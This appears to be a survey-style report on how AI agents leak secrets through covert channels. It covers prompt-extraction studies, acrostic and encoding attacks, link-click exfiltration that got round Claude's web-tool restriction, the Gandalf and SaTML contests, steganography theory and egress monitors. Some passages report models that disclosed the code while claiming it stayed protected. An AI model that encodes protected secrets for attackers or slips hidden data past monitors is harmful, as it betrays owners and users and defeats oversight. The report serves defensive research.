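Adding up the most bits each question can leak gives a safe upper limit for a series of questions, but the actual danger can be far lower. For example, "Is the code 4713?" and "Is the code above 4713?" both have two possible answers, so each leaks at most one bit. Fourteen well-chosen "above" questions are enough to find a four-digit code, whereas 14 direct guesses find it only 0.14% of the time.

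### Bits per second in military systems

Military computer security used such estimates in the 1980s. The US Department of Defense (1985) issued criteria for evaluating computers that handled secrets at several levels of classification. A program working with highly classified data was not supposed to signal to one with a lower clearance, but both ran on the same machine and could affect each other through its shared resources.

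One section of the criteria, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, set thresholds in bits per second. It classed a channel of more than 100 bits per second as "high", because many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and a system that leaked data that fast could hardly be called secure. It considered channels below 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings, since removing them could slow the system for everyone. It also required systems, where possible, to be able to record the use of any channel that could exceed 0.1 bits per second.

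These limits do little to protect a password. At 1 bit per second, a four-digit code leaks in 14 seconds and the 16-character key in about a minute and a half. Even at one bit every ten seconds, the key leaks in 16 minutes.

The US National Computer Security Center's 1993 guide to covert channel analysis, one of *The Rainbow Books*, explained how to measure a channel's capacity. An analyst timed the operations that sent and received each symbol, then counted N(t), the number of different messages that could fit into a time t. The capacity was the value that (log₂ N(t))/t approached as t grew. Analysts were to assume the worst case, with no noise, no other programs running, and no time lost to coordination between sender and receiver. Other programs could slow a channel by up to about 75%, but analysts could not count on them to be running.

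The guide describes two channels in the Secure Xenix operating system. In one, the sender either filled a shared table of files or left space in it, and the receiver tried to open a file to see whether there was room. This channel carried 47.63 bits per second, enough to send the 16-character key in two seconds. In the other, the sender either put a file in a directory or left it empty, and the receiver tried to delete the directory, which worked only if it was empty. This channel carried 0.512 bits per second, a rate low enough to count as acceptable in most settings, but it could still send the key in about three minutes.

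The guide said that no specific policy justified the thresholds of 0.1 and 1 bit per second, and it gave two examples to show why the limit should depend on what was at stake. In one, a system processes up to 10,000 satellite images of crops, each about two million bits. A channel of 10,000 bits per second would leak only 18 images an hour, less than 0.2% of the total, so the guide judged even that speed tolerable. In the other, a system generates 64-bit encryption keys that last for an eight-hour session. A channel of 0.1 bits per second would leak a key in under 11 minutes, so the guide suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second, at which each key would expire before it had fully leaked.

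### Short messages and zero capacity

Moskowitz and Kang (1994) pointed out in *Covert Channels* that a channel can have zero capacity and still deliver a short secret, because capacity describes the rate a channel can sustain over long messages. In their example, the sender can transmit one bit perfectly in the first unit of time, but each later bit takes twice as long as the one before, so sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 units. The average rate, n/(2ⁿ − 1), approaches zero as n grows, so the capacity is zero, even though a four-bit message takes only 15 units.

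If one unit is a millisecond, this channel can leak a 14-bit door code in about 16 seconds. Leaking the 96 bits of the 16-character key would take far longer than the age of the universe. The channel's capacity of zero is therefore an accurate measure of the threat to the key, but it is misleading for secrets as short as the door code.

In Moskowitz and Kang's other example, a channel sends 100 bits without error in the first instant and only noise afterwards. Its capacity is also zero, but those 100 bits would be enough for the key. The 1993 guide says that capacity calculations normally apply only to channels that can continue indefinitely, and that a short-lived channel becomes a real threat if it can leak a large amount of data. Moskowitz and Kang argue that even a small leak can be a threat.

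"Covert Channels – Here to Stay?" proposed judging a covert channel by a "small message criterion" as well as by its capacity. The criterion covers how many bits the message has, how long it takes to send, and how accurately it arrives. The system's designer decides which combinations are tolerable. The paper sets no limits, since these depend on how sensitive the message is.

Moskowitz and Kang also showed that adding noise to a covert channel can slow down legitimate updates. In a database with copies at several security levels, an update goes through only if every user's copy accepts it, so a high-level user can signal a bit to a low-level one by accepting or rejecting an update. The system can disguise the signal by making other users reject updates at random. With 13 other users who each reject 10% of the time, Moskowitz and Kang's formulas give a capacity of about 0.15 bits per update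 instead of 1. But if everyone rejects at that rate, a legitimate update needs almost five attempts on average.

### What carries over to an agent

The thresholds in bits per second don't suit agents well. They were meant for programs that could signal to each other continuously, whereas a stranger writing to an agent may need only one reply. If a single email reveals a four-digit code, it doesn't matter whether the agent took a second or a week to write it. Time still matters if the owner changes the secret often, as in the guide's example of session keys. For most passwords, the number of bits per reply and the number of replies matter more than the rate.

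Moskowitz and Kang's criterion fits agents much better, because passwords and door codes are short messages. *Steganography Without Modification* (Mächtle et al., 2026) similarly notes that even 32 bits hidden in a single exchange with a language model can be very useful, for example to point to an item in a public dataset or to set up a larger covert channel. Thirty-two bits is also more than enough for two door codes.

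Military analysts assumed the worst case and didn't count on other programs to slow the channel. An owner likewise shouldn't count on the model's mistakes to slow a leak, because mistakes become rarer as models improve and an attacker can correct many of them.

The old method of listing channels is much harder to apply to text. An analyst of an operating system could search its code for every shared variable that one program could change and another could read. That search was laborious and could miss things, but the code was finite. Nobody can list every feature of English text that a stranger might ask an agent to vary. Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, lists sixteen carriers in agents' outgoing messages, including invisible characters, synonyms, the order of data fields and the timing of messages. The list omits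 acrostics and word lengths. Some of Metere's rewriting steps might destroy them anyway, but measuring the capacity of known carriers doesn't establish a limit on what a new one could carry.

An upper limit on the bits a text can carry under any encoding, known or unknown, has to be based on the number of possible replies. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) sets such a limit one token at a time. A checker accepts only tokens that the model was sufficiently likely to have produced. If it would accept A different tokens at some position, that position carries at most log₂ A bits, and the limit for the whole text is the sum over all positions.

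For free text, this limit is usually too high to protect a password. If the agent has only four acceptable choices at each position, a reply of 50 tokens can carry 100 bits, more than the 16-character key contains. *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (2026) instead estimates capacity by adding up the surprise of each token the model chose. A token with a probability of one in eight adds 3 bits, and a certain token adds none. Predictable text can therefore carry little without disturbing the model's usual choice of words. But the stranger at the guesthouse can ask for odd wording, and if the owner doesn't object, the poem can carry more than this estimate.

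The limit becomes useful when ordinary software restricts what the agent can send. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, considers a program that reduces each request from the model to either one of a fixed set of permitted actions or a refusal. With 15 permitted actions there are 16 outcomes, so each request conveys at most 4 bits. Leakage budgets, which limit the total over many messages, are based on such counts.

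Metere notes that even an agent limited to a single fixed reply can always leak one bit by choosing whether to send it or stay silent.

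## What models give away in tests

A text's capacity to carry a secret matters only if the model uses it. Most published tests plant a secret in a model's instructions, tell the model to protect it, and then try to extract it. Their definitions of a leak vary widely, and many of their scoring rules wouldn't count the guesthouse poem as one.

### Asking 363 models for a code

Zoppi Serpa and colleagues ran by far the largest of these tests, with 363 text models. Earlier games of this kind, including Gandalf and a 2024 capture-the-flag contest, covered ten models at most. The models came from OpenRouter, a service that sells access to models from many companies, and the list was fixed on 6 October 2026. Each model had to keep the same random 16-character code secret, under the instruction that forbids poetry, riddles and acrostics by name.

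The attacker was an AI agent that ran on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and took directions from a human researcher. It could reach the other models only through a program that inserted the code, checked each reply for it, and blanked it out before passing the reply on. The attacker therefore learned when it had succeeded but never saw the code, which it could otherwise have used against the next model.

Of the 363 models, 296 revealed the code and 50 did not. The other 17 could not be tested, for example because they produced only audio or were no longer available. Most of the successful requests asked the model to do a routine clerical task on its own instructions, and the output included the code with the rest of the text.

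| What the request asked for | Models that first gave up the code this way |
|---|---|
| A translation, local adaptation or paraphrase of the instructions in another language | 166 |
| A paraphrase in simpler English | 67 |
| A completed form describing the conversation | 21 |
| Deliberation in a part of the reply that users supposedly could not see | 18 |
| A role-play of attacker and target together | 8 |
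| A new layout, such as numbered lines | 6 |
| Something else | 10 |

These counts can't be used to rank the techniques, because the researchers stopped testing a model once it revealed the code. They tried translation into French first, on every model, so they tried the English paraphrase only on models that hadn't revealed the code in French. A request to number the lines might have worked on 200 models if it had come first. The researchers also didn't repeat each request a fixed number of times, so the results don't show whether a given model leaks the code every time or once in fifty tries.

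Some models revealed the code while refusing a request. One MiniMax model correctly identified a long fake audit manual as an attack, but quoted the code when explaining what the attack was meant to extract, and added that the code remained protected. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote in a supposedly hidden comment that the request was a trick to obtain the code, and included the code in the same sentence. Training a model to recognise attacks evidently doesn't guarantee that it will keep the secret.

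The newest models did much better. The 50 that didn't leak secrets include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, Opus 5 and 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, every GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 model on the list, Google's Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash, and xAI's Grok 4.6 and 4.7. Slightly older models from the same families did leak, among them Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.5. Claude Sonnet 5 first leaked in response to a request in Sesotho, and Opus 4.7 in response to one in Pangasinan, a language of the Philippines. Later versions weren't always safer, since GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 leaked and GPT-5 did not.

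After making the easy captures, the human and the agent held about 2,700 more conversations with the remaining models and made only one more capture. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues still consider a failure to capture weak evidence of a model's resistance, since it covers only the techniques they tried.

The test counted only the code itself as a capture, which is its main limitation for studying covert leakage. One family of late attempts used adversarial poetry and invented languages, such as Tolkien's Quenya, and produced no captures in 44 conversations with eight resistant models. Adversarial poetry usually means writing the attacker's request in verse rather than asking the model for verse that carries a code. In either case, the program would have missed a hidden code. The 50 models that did not reveal the code may be equally good at refusing to write acrostics of their secrets, but this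 test can't show whether they are.

The scoring did not require letter case to match. The form that beat 21 models asked for codes in capitals, and the example reply printed in the paper does not preserve the code's original capitalization. The code contains 14 letters, so an attacker would have 16,384 versions left to try. That reply leaked about 81 of the code's 95 bits. It seems reasonable to count this as a capture, but a yes-or-no score does not distinguish it from a complete leak.

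Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026), in *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, tested whether models would reveal their instructions when asked for them in a particular format or encoding. They wrote 80 sets of instructions containing invented keys and policies, and kept the 46 that all seven models protected when asked directly. They first checked on harmless text that each model could produce the requested format, so that a model that couldn't write Morse code, for example, wouldn't be counted as refusing to leak. A second model judged whether each reply disclosed anything, including fragments and encoded text.

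Requests for configuration-file formats often succeeded more than 90% of the time. Character-level encodings, such as simple letter ciphers, worked less often. Adding one word to a request could substantially change its success rate. The seven models were mostly small or old, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, so these rates probably overstate what a current frontier model would do. Scoring was again yes or no, so a leaked variable name counted as much as a whole key.

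### Secrets that colour a story

Unlike in both of those tests, nobody asks for the secret in the story experiment by Holtzman and West. Their 15 secret words were five objects such as "violin", five abstractions such as "patience", and five neutral words such as "bracket" and "Tuesday". A guesser then had to match a word to one of two stories. It was normally the same model as the writer, in a new conversation.

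When Holtzman and West tested each pair of stories in only one order, DeepSeek V3.2, as the guesser, picked the first story 76% of the time. They therefore ran every pair in both orders, so that a model that always picks the first story scores 50%, the same as random guessing.

Llama 4 Maverick's stories scored highest, at 79%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 at 78%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at about 70% and Grok 4 at 64%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 were slightly below chance, at 45% and 42%. Opus matched DeepSeek's stories 87% of the time, more often than DeepSeek did, so the signal seems to be in the text rather than in something only copies of the same model can recognize. When 15 random nouns replaced the chosen words, the scores for Llama, Opus, DeepSeek and Sonnet fell to between 60% and 70%.

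The evidence is weaker than 420 comparisons per model would suggest, because each model wrote only one story per word. All 420 comparisons reuse the same 15 stories, so one very revealing story improves the score in dozens of them. The significance tests treat the comparisons as independent and therefore overstate the certainty of the results. The general pattern is still hard to dismiss, since it recurs across several models and three sets of words.

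Under the stronger instruction to avoid every association with the secret, accuracy dropped to about 26% for Llama, Opus and Sonnet, and to 9% for GPT-5.4. An attacker can reverse guesses that are usually wrong, so the leak is easier to judge in bits. If errors are equally common for both words, an accuracy of 79% conveys about 0.26 bits and an accuracy of 9% about 0.57. For GPT-5.4, the stronger instruction raised the leak from roughly 0.02 bits to 0.57.

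The stronger instruction did help when guessers had to name the word outright. With up to 20 attempts, they succeeded in 45 of 210 trials under the ordinary instruction and in 2 of 210 under the stronger one. Avoiding the secret therefore exposes it to a reader who has a shortlist, even though it protects the secret from one who has no idea what it might be.

Under the stronger instruction, Sonnet 4.6 set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, even when the secret was "copper" or "entropy". When the secret was "lighthouse", it avoided that setting and wrote about a hospital waiting room. A reader who knew its usual setting could identify the secret from the missing lighthouse.

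Short jokes brought every model back to between 46% and 55%. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets. For the other four, "cactus", "entropy", "nostalgia" and "patience", it told a joke about a library, which it also told when it had no secret. Neither joke helped the guesser. But if Opus repeats the same choice for each secret, an attacker with a table of jokes and secrets could narrow 15 words to 4 on hearing the library joke, and would learn about 0.8 bits per joke on average. One joke per word is too few to tell whether the choice is repeatable or due to chance. The null result therefore rules out hints that a reader without such a table could see, but it doesn't prove that the jokes were independent of the secret.

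Larger models leaked more. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no detectable leak, while the 70-billion version reached 84%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest model scored 59% and the two larger ones scored 83 to 84%. Holtzman and West suggest that larger models keep track of their instructions over longer texts and have more things they could write about, so the secret more often determines what they choose when the options are close.

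Holtzman and West also tried a decoy, telling the model to focus on a second, unrelated word. This worked best on Llama 4, where detection of the real secret fell to 51% and the decoy showed up in 71% of comparisons. Detection of the real secret fell by 16 to 19 points for Opus and DeepSeek, but Sonnet showed no such shift. They think these results are probably near the best a decoy can do in practice.

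### Does a random key leak too?

A hint about one of 15 words doesn't show that a random key leaks unprompted. The guesser only had to choose between two stories, and a key has none of the associations that revealed the words. Even a reader who always picked the right word from the 15 would gain only 3.9 bits, and the key contains 95.3.

Random digits can also leak because models tend to avoid a number they are protecting. To measure this leakage, Fairoze and colleagues drew 1,000 random numbers for each of eight models and each length of secret, then collected ten replies per number to each of a set of ordinary requests. They trained decoders on most of the replies and tested them on the rest. All eight models refused every direct request for the secret.

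The decoders recovered every two-digit number in full from both Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. There are only 100 two-digit numbers, so the decoders had probably seen most of the test numbers during training. The four-digit result is more informative because most of those numbers were new to the decoders. The best attack recovered 82% of them exactly from Opus and 44% from Gemini, while blind guessing would succeed once in 10,000 tries. The 82% rate on Opus required the attacker to choose each request based on the digits already recovered, and the rate fell to 44% when the requests were fixed in advance.

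Longer numbers were much safer. For eight-digit numbers, the best attack got 41% of individual digits right on Gemini. If the digits were independent, it would recover the whole number about once in 1,250 tries. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast never leaked more than chance for numbers with four or more digits.

The guesthouse's door code is therefore within this attack's range, at least on some models, but a 16-character key is well outside it. The attacker also needs to know the secret's length, and the owner's instructions must identify the value as something to protect. Emphatic instructions increase the leakage. On Opus 4.6, the decoder got 5% of digits right when the instruction was a single terse line and 64% when it was a long confidentiality policy.

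Private facts seem to leak more weakly. Fairoze and colleagues trained a classifier to infer facts about a user's health or finances from Opus's routine writing. At a false-positive rate of 2.4%, it detected 14% of the true facts, compared with 8% for a model that just read the text and judged it.

### Refusals that answer a guess

An agent can reveal a secret without writing anything about it. The instruction Zoppi Serpa and colleagues used also told models neither to confirm nor to deny guesses, and some models followed this in a way that confirmed them. The researchers asked three models to repeat lists of three-character strings. Some lists contained only random strings, and others also contained the first three characters of the code.

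| Model | Refusals, random strings only | Refusals, with the code's first three characters | Refusals, with the capital changed to a small letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 0 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Zoppi Serpa and colleagues ran only twenty trials per condition and present the result as an observation rather than a systematic study. If DeepSeek's rates are accurate, one reply gives about 0.3 bits of information to an attacker who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the code contained the fragment. Some of MiMo's replies revealed more. They repeated the whole list except the matching string and included an explanation that the omitted item overlapped with something confidential, which identified one string out of more than twenty.

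MiMo v2.6 Pro is one of the 50 models that kept their secret in the main test. It never printed the code for the attacker, but an attacker who guessed part of the code could confirm that the guess was right. Gemini's replies gave the attacker no information, even though it repeated part of its own secret, because it treated the matching string like all the others.

### Which link, how many and when

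An agent that browses the web also leaks information through its requests. A website's owner can see which of the site's pages an agent opens, in what order and when, even if the agent types nothing.

Anthropic designed Claude's web tool not to open addresses that the model had composed itself, so that the model could not add private data to the end of an address. Willison (2026) describes in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* how Ayush Paul got round this rule in July 2026. The tool would also follow links on pages it had already opened, so Paul built a site with a link for each letter and gave Claude a pretext for spelling out facts about its user one link at a time. From the sequence of pages Claude opened, all at addresses Paul had written, he could read the user's name, home city and employer. With 26 links, each click carries up to 4.7 bits, the same as the first letter of a line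 in an acrostic. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on the pages it opens.

Paul's site had to persuade the model to spell something. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, November 2026) describes an attack that needs no spelling and relies on the agent opening links that are useful for its task. Suppose a user has asked why influenza can be more dangerous than COVID-19 for children. The attacker's page offers further reading on clinical outcomes or on biological mechanisms. The agent opens the second, and the next page offers immune response or the development of the disease. After two clicks, the site's owner has a good idea of what the agent is researching, although the agent has only chosen useful reading.

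Liang and colleagues compared six things that a website can observe. In each trial, the agent's task matched one of four topics and the attacker tried to tell which, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The last column gives the estimated information per decoded signal, out of a possible 2 bits, assuming wrong answers are spread evenly over the other three topics.

| What the website observes | Trials with a usable signal | Correct topic, when there was a signal | Approximate bits |
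|---|---|---|---|
| Which link the agent opens | 98.7% | 93.8% | 1.6 |
| Whether it opens a given link | 95.8% | 89.6% | 1.4 |
| How many requests it makes | 90.2% | 73.5% | 0.7 |
| The order of its requests | 94.1% | 67.9% | 0.6 |
| How much data it downloads | 41.5% | 62.4% | 0.4 |
| The delay before a request | 87.3% | 58.6% | 0.4 |

Timing was the least accurate signal because network delays distort it. It is more useful to someone who can watch a whole encrypted conversation. McDonald and Bar Or did this and recognised topics from the size and timing of each piece of a reply.

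Offering more topics did not help the attacker. With 16 topics, each click could in principle carry 4 bits, but accuracy fell to 50%, so it carried about 1 bit, less than with four topics. When the topics overlapped in meaning, accuracy fell as low as 13%. Reaching the full 4 bits requires the agent to tell the topics apart, which it often can't do when choosing among 16 similar articles.

Liang and colleagues therefore built an attack that asks many small questions, each based on the last answer. They tested it on four agents, each running on three different models, with 500 questions from the StackExchange forums. The attack used about 6.5 menus per question and produced a usable trail in 94% of cases. From those trails it reconstructed the concepts in the user's question with an average F1 score of 0.89. F1 combines the share of true concepts found with the share of guesses that were correct,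 and 1 is perfect. In a second set of conversations, the attack inferred facts about the users, such as where they lived and their interests, with a score of 0.80.

Four existing defences for agents lowered these scores by at most 0.03, because no request contained any private text for them to catch. Liang and colleagues designed a defence that downloads a fixed quantity of material that doesn't depend on the private context, then lets the agent choose from the local copies. This cut both scores to 0.39, but it also fetches pages that the agent doesn't need.

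These results concern topics and personal details. An attacker can easily build a menu of articles around topics, but the digits of a door code would give an agent no reason to choose one article over another. To extract a credential through links, an attacker would still need an instruction like Paul's that ties the choice of link to the secret.

### Bits per reply

The guesthouse owner would most like to know how many bits of a random secret an AI agent reveals in a single reply when a stranger asks for a text whose form depends on that secret. No study from 2026 seems to have measured this under controlled conditions, although several come close.

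The closest experiment is another by Fairoze and colleagues, in which planted instructions made a personal assistant encode its user's nine-digit US Social Security number in a prearranged feature of its output. On Claude Opus 4.6, the attacker recovered the first digit in 97.1% of trials and the other eight in 76.5% of those, so it recovered the whole number in about 74% of trials. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, it recovered the whole number in about 41%. Neither model disclosed the number when asked directly. This is good evidence that capable models will encode a secret they refuse to state. But Fairoze and colleagues trained the attacker to find instructions that worked, so the rates apply to a determined attack through one chosen feature. They don't show how acrostics compare with word lengths, or how much a partly wrong reply reveals.

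For each carrier on his list, Metere used an ordinary program to hide a random secret in a harmless message. He then sent the message through his defence and counted the bits that a decoder could still recover. The program never refuses or miscounts letters, as a model might, so the test measures how well the defence works but not whether a model would cooperate.

In *SNEAK* (2026), a model writes a clue about a secret word for an ally who already knows it. An outsider model reads the clue and a list of candidate words, and the leakage score is the probability it assigns to the secret word. This score converts easily to bits and counts partial leaks, but the clues reveal the word through their meaning rather than their form.

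Meier and colleagues tested a tampered model more directly by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to hide a four-letter key, written as 32 bits, in the first 32 tokens of its replies. The model got unseen keys exactly right 87% of the time on prompts from its training and 56% of the time on new ones.

An equivalent test of an untampered model wouldn't be difficult to run. Researchers would draw a new random secret for each trial, ask for a poem or sentence whose form depends on it, and use an ordinary program to count the possible secrets consistent with each reply. Refusals would count as replies, since they can also depend on the secret. Asking for the same form with a harmless value, as Sahu and colleagues did with their formats, would distinguish models that refuse from models that can't count letters. Repeating each request with a second secret would show whether the reply changes.

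Vasileva's tests show that models can spell a given word with the first letters of their sentences. We do not yet know how often they would do this if the letters came from a password they had been told to protect.

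## Inspecting or rewriting the text before it leaves

An owner who can't predict what a model will do with a secret can still try to keep it from reaching the stranger. The simplest defence is to tell the model not to reveal it. Software can also search each reply for the secret, a second model can judge the reply, and a rewriter can change every reply, suspicious or not. A search for "4713" would miss the guesthouse poem. A judge might catch it, and a thorough rewriter would almost certainly destroy the code, although other leaks would survive.

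### Telling the model to keep the secret

An instruction to keep a secret makes the model less likely to leak it but doesn't check the text the model writes. How much the instruction helps depends on the request, and it works well against blunt ones. The eight models that Fairoze and colleagues tested refused every blunt request, even an order to repeat the whole prompt.

It works less well against leaks that nobody asked for. When Holtzman and West gave models a word without asking them to hide it, guessers matched the word to the right story 97 to 100% of the time for four of the five main models. Telling the model not to reveal the word cut this match rate by 20 to 27 points for Llama 4, DeepSeek and Sonnet, but Opus's rate was 78% either way. Moving the word from the system prompt, where owners put their instructions, to the user's message raised the rate from 78% to 94% for DeepSeek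 and from 70% to 87% for Sonnet. An agent may therefore guard a password less well if it finds the password in an email.

An instruction works only through the model's own judgement, so it doesn't block any carrier. A model can still leak secrets through acrostics, word lengths, rhymes and parity if it doesn't recognise the request as a breach, or if it has obeyed an injected instruction instead.

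### Searching the reply for the secret

A secret scanner searches outgoing text for known secrets or for strings that look like credentials. It is fast and takes little compute, and a model can't persuade it to ignore a match. But it misses every style carrier described so far, because none of them puts the secret itself in the text.

The owner could widen the search with a program that also reads the first letters of lines, counts the letters in words, and undoes common encodings. For a short code, this soon produces false alarms. If the program decodes every reply in 100 ways, each giving one four-digit number, an innocent reply will match the door code by chance about 1% of the time. With 10,000 decodings the figure is 63%, so most of the agent's innocent replies would be blocked. A random 16-character key almost never matches by chance, even with millions of decodings. The search still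 finds only the encodings that somebody thought to include.

### Asking a second model to judge

A judge model assesses whether the reply, usually read together with the request, reveals the secret. Unlike a string search, it can recognise the secret when it has been translated or hidden in a riddle.

In 2023, the AI security company Lakera let the public test two defences in Gandalf, a game in which players try to extract a password from a model. On the third level, a program blocked any reply that contained the password. Players got round it by having the model put hyphens between the letters or write in pig Latin. On the fourth level, a second GPT model read each exchange. It caught the pig Latin, but it checked each exchange separately, so players could ask for half the password at a time.

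The seventh level combined word lists with models that judged both the request and the reply, but a request for an acrostic still got through. The model wrote nine lines whose first letters spelled DEBUTANTE, starting with "D is for the discreet way we must keep it". Still, only 8% of players got past this level.

A secret encoded in word lengths should be harder for a judge to catch than an acrostic, since the judge would have to count letters and know the convention. If the stranger's message states the convention, a judge that reads the message has a good chance of catching the leak. If the convention is in a web page that the agent opened earlier, the judge needs to read that page too, and an attacker can put instructions for the judge there. The rhyming couplet narrows the password from 10,000 possible words to 40, but a judge asked whether the reply reveals the password could reasonably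 answer no.

### The 2024 contest

*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) is the organisers' report on a contest at a machine-learning security conference, in which teams built such defences and then attacked each other's. Each defence protected a random six-character code in the prompt of GPT-3.5 or Llama-2 70B. A team could write an instruction, a short Python program that filtered the output, and a prompt for a model that filtered it again, each at most 512 characters long. The organisers tested every entry on ordinary exam questions, which ruled out defences that refused everything. They accepted 44 of 72 entries.

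The three winning teams all put decoy codes in the prompt, so that a model that leaked a code might reveal the wrong one. Their programs also removed the real code and common variations of it. One team's filter caught the code when it was encoded in base64 or hexadecimal. Two of the teams also changed the output to all capitals or random case, then had a model restore normal English capitalisation, which destroyed the pattern of capitals in any leaked code.

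That last trick removes one bit for each letter in the code. A random six-character code contains about five letters, so an attacker who can't tell capitals from lowercase letters has about 32 candidates left, and the rules allowed only ten guesses. One attacking team avoided guessing by making the model write a word for each character and repeat it a different number of times for a digit, a lowercase letter and a capital, so the information survived changes to the case of the words.

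Attackers broke all 44 defences at least once. To get past decoys, they asked the model to ignore the ones they had already collected. One attacker faced a filter that searched for the code's characters, and got the model to output the numbers that computers use to represent them, which the filter let through unchanged. Attackers extracted a code in only 4% of the 137,063 conversations, but an attacker needed to succeed only once.

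Some filters helped the attackers. A filter that replaced the code's characters wherever they appeared revealed which letters were in it, since an attacker could ask an innocent question about the alphabet and see which were missing from the answer. Other defences responded differently when the exact code appeared, so attackers could test a possible code without using up one of their ten guesses.

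Six of the seven best defences ran on Llama-2, which was worse at following instructions. One winning team explained that it was harder to make GPT-3.5 leak the secret, but when it did, it could follow instructions for complicated encodings that the filters missed. Llama-2 leaked the secret more easily but usually changed it only slightly, so a filter could catch it.

### What has changed since

Both of the contest's models are now obsolete, so its break rates are a poor guide to current ones. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues found that the best models of 2026 are much harder to persuade. These models can also follow rules about form far more accurately, so if the winning team's explanation is right, a string filter now protects less in the rare cases where the model cooperates.

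In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) measured how much combining the defences helps. They ran a randomised version of the game in late 2024, with 15,448 players and three OpenAI models. Players faced a string check, a judge model and a long, detailed instruction separately, in random order. Those who beat all three went on to a level that combined the defences, and between 2.9% and 6.4% of these players beat that level too, depending on the chatbot's task. When the researchers sent the last message of each session to every defence, only 14.5% of the attacks were blocked by all three. The defences often caught different attacks, which explains why combining them helps.

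Pfister and colleagues also found that adding the long instruction made the model's answers to ordinary questions shorter and changed their content, even when the model didn't refuse. These drawbacks would not show up in a count of refusals.

*Hacking Gandalf* describes one player's attempt at the game in 2026. The player could still get past the first seven levels with translations, partial answers and spelling. The eighth level, which layers several defences, caught everything the player tried, including acrostics, ciphers and yes-or-no questions about single letters. Other people's published solutions failed too, and the player suspects that Lakera adds each one to the defence. One person's failure is weak evidence, but it suggests that a current detector can recognise an ordinary request for an acrostic.

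### Hidden messages that no inspector can find

Better judges will catch more, but mathematicians have shown that some hidden messages can evade any judge. In the standard example, two prisoners, Alice and Bob, plan an escape by letter while a warden reads everything they write. The warden punishes them for any sign of a secret message, so their letters must look like ordinary ones.

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, work first presented in 1998, treats the warden's task as a statistical test. Let P_C(x) be the probability of a text x when Alice writes normally, and P_S(x) its probability when she hides a message. The relative entropy measures how different the two distributions are:

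D(P_C‖P_S) = Σ P_C(x) log₂(P_C(x)/P_S(x))

If the relative entropy between the distributions of innocent letters and letters with hidden messages is zero, the distributions are identical, and reading a letter doesn't help the warden guess whether it hides a message. Cachin calls this perfect security. If the relative entropy is at most ε bits, a warden who never accuses an innocent writer must miss a hidden message with probability at least 2^(−ε), which is 93% for ε = 0.1. Small differences add up over many letters. For 100 independent letters, the minimum falls to 2^(−10), so a good enough test might miss only one such series in a thousand.

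Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002), in *Provably Secure Steganography*, considered a warden with realistic computing power. They define the warden's advantage as the difference between the chance of an alarm when the letters contain hidden messages and the chance when they don't. They proved that Alice and Bob can make this advantage negligible under the following assumptions:

- One-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography relies on them, but nobody has proved that they exist.
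- Alice and Bob share a key that the warden doesn't have.
- Alice can draw as many samples of ordinary messages as she needs, each with exactly the right probabilities.
- Ordinary messages are varied enough that no part of them is too predictable.

Hopper and colleagues warn that perfect sampling is the weakest point, because a human writer, for example, may not be able to produce independent samples. Cachin similarly cautions that an encrypted message is perfectly secure wherever random bits are normal, because it is indistinguishable from them, but no warden would let prisoners exchange random bits. The proofs cover only text that matches what the warden actually considers ordinary.

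A language model comes closer than a person to perfect sampling, because software can compute the probability of each next word and control how the word is drawn. *Provably Secure Disambiguating Neural Linguistic Steganography* (2024) applies the same standards of security to text from neural language models. In *Public-Key Steganography*, von Ahn and Hopper showed that two parties who have never exchanged a secret can also send undetectable messages, again under computational assumptions. A stranger therefore doesn't need to put a secret key in a message that the owner can read.

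These results matter most if the attacker controls the software that samples the agent's words, or has tampered with the model. A stranger who can only ask for a poem is in a much weaker position, because the model departs from its ordinary distribution when it changes its wording to fit a rule. A detector may well catch the nine lines of "D is for" and "E is for" in Gandalf, where the pattern is obvious. "Rain is coming now" is harder to catch because a statistical test has only four common words to examine.

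### Rewriting every reply

Some hidden messages may be undetectable, but the owner can still try to destroy them. Metere gives this as his reason for basing his monitor on rewriting and capacity limits. All of an agent's outgoing text passes through a single point, where software applies a fixed sequence of steps.

The monitor first removes carriers of hidden data that have no legitimate use. It deletes invisible characters, replaces lookalike letters such as a Cyrillic "о" in an English word, and puts the fields of structured data into a standard order. The reader still sees the same message. The monitor then reduces repeated spaces and punctuation before standardising the language itself. It replaces each word in a group of synonyms with one chosen member, and similarly chooses one form for contractions and for active and passive sentences.

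An alternative to these language rules is to have a model rephrase the whole message. The model's prompt tells it to treat the message as data, and an attacker can't change the prompt because it is fixed in the program. Metere admits that a clever enough message might still get the model to obey it. If the model is unavailable, the message goes out without being rephrased.

The monitor also gives each destination an allowance of hidden bits that refills at a set rate, as in a token bucket. A scanner estimates how many hidden bits a message could carry and subtracts that number from the allowance. For example, a block of n base64 characters uses up to 6n bits. When the allowance runs out, the monitor delays or cancels further suspicious messages.

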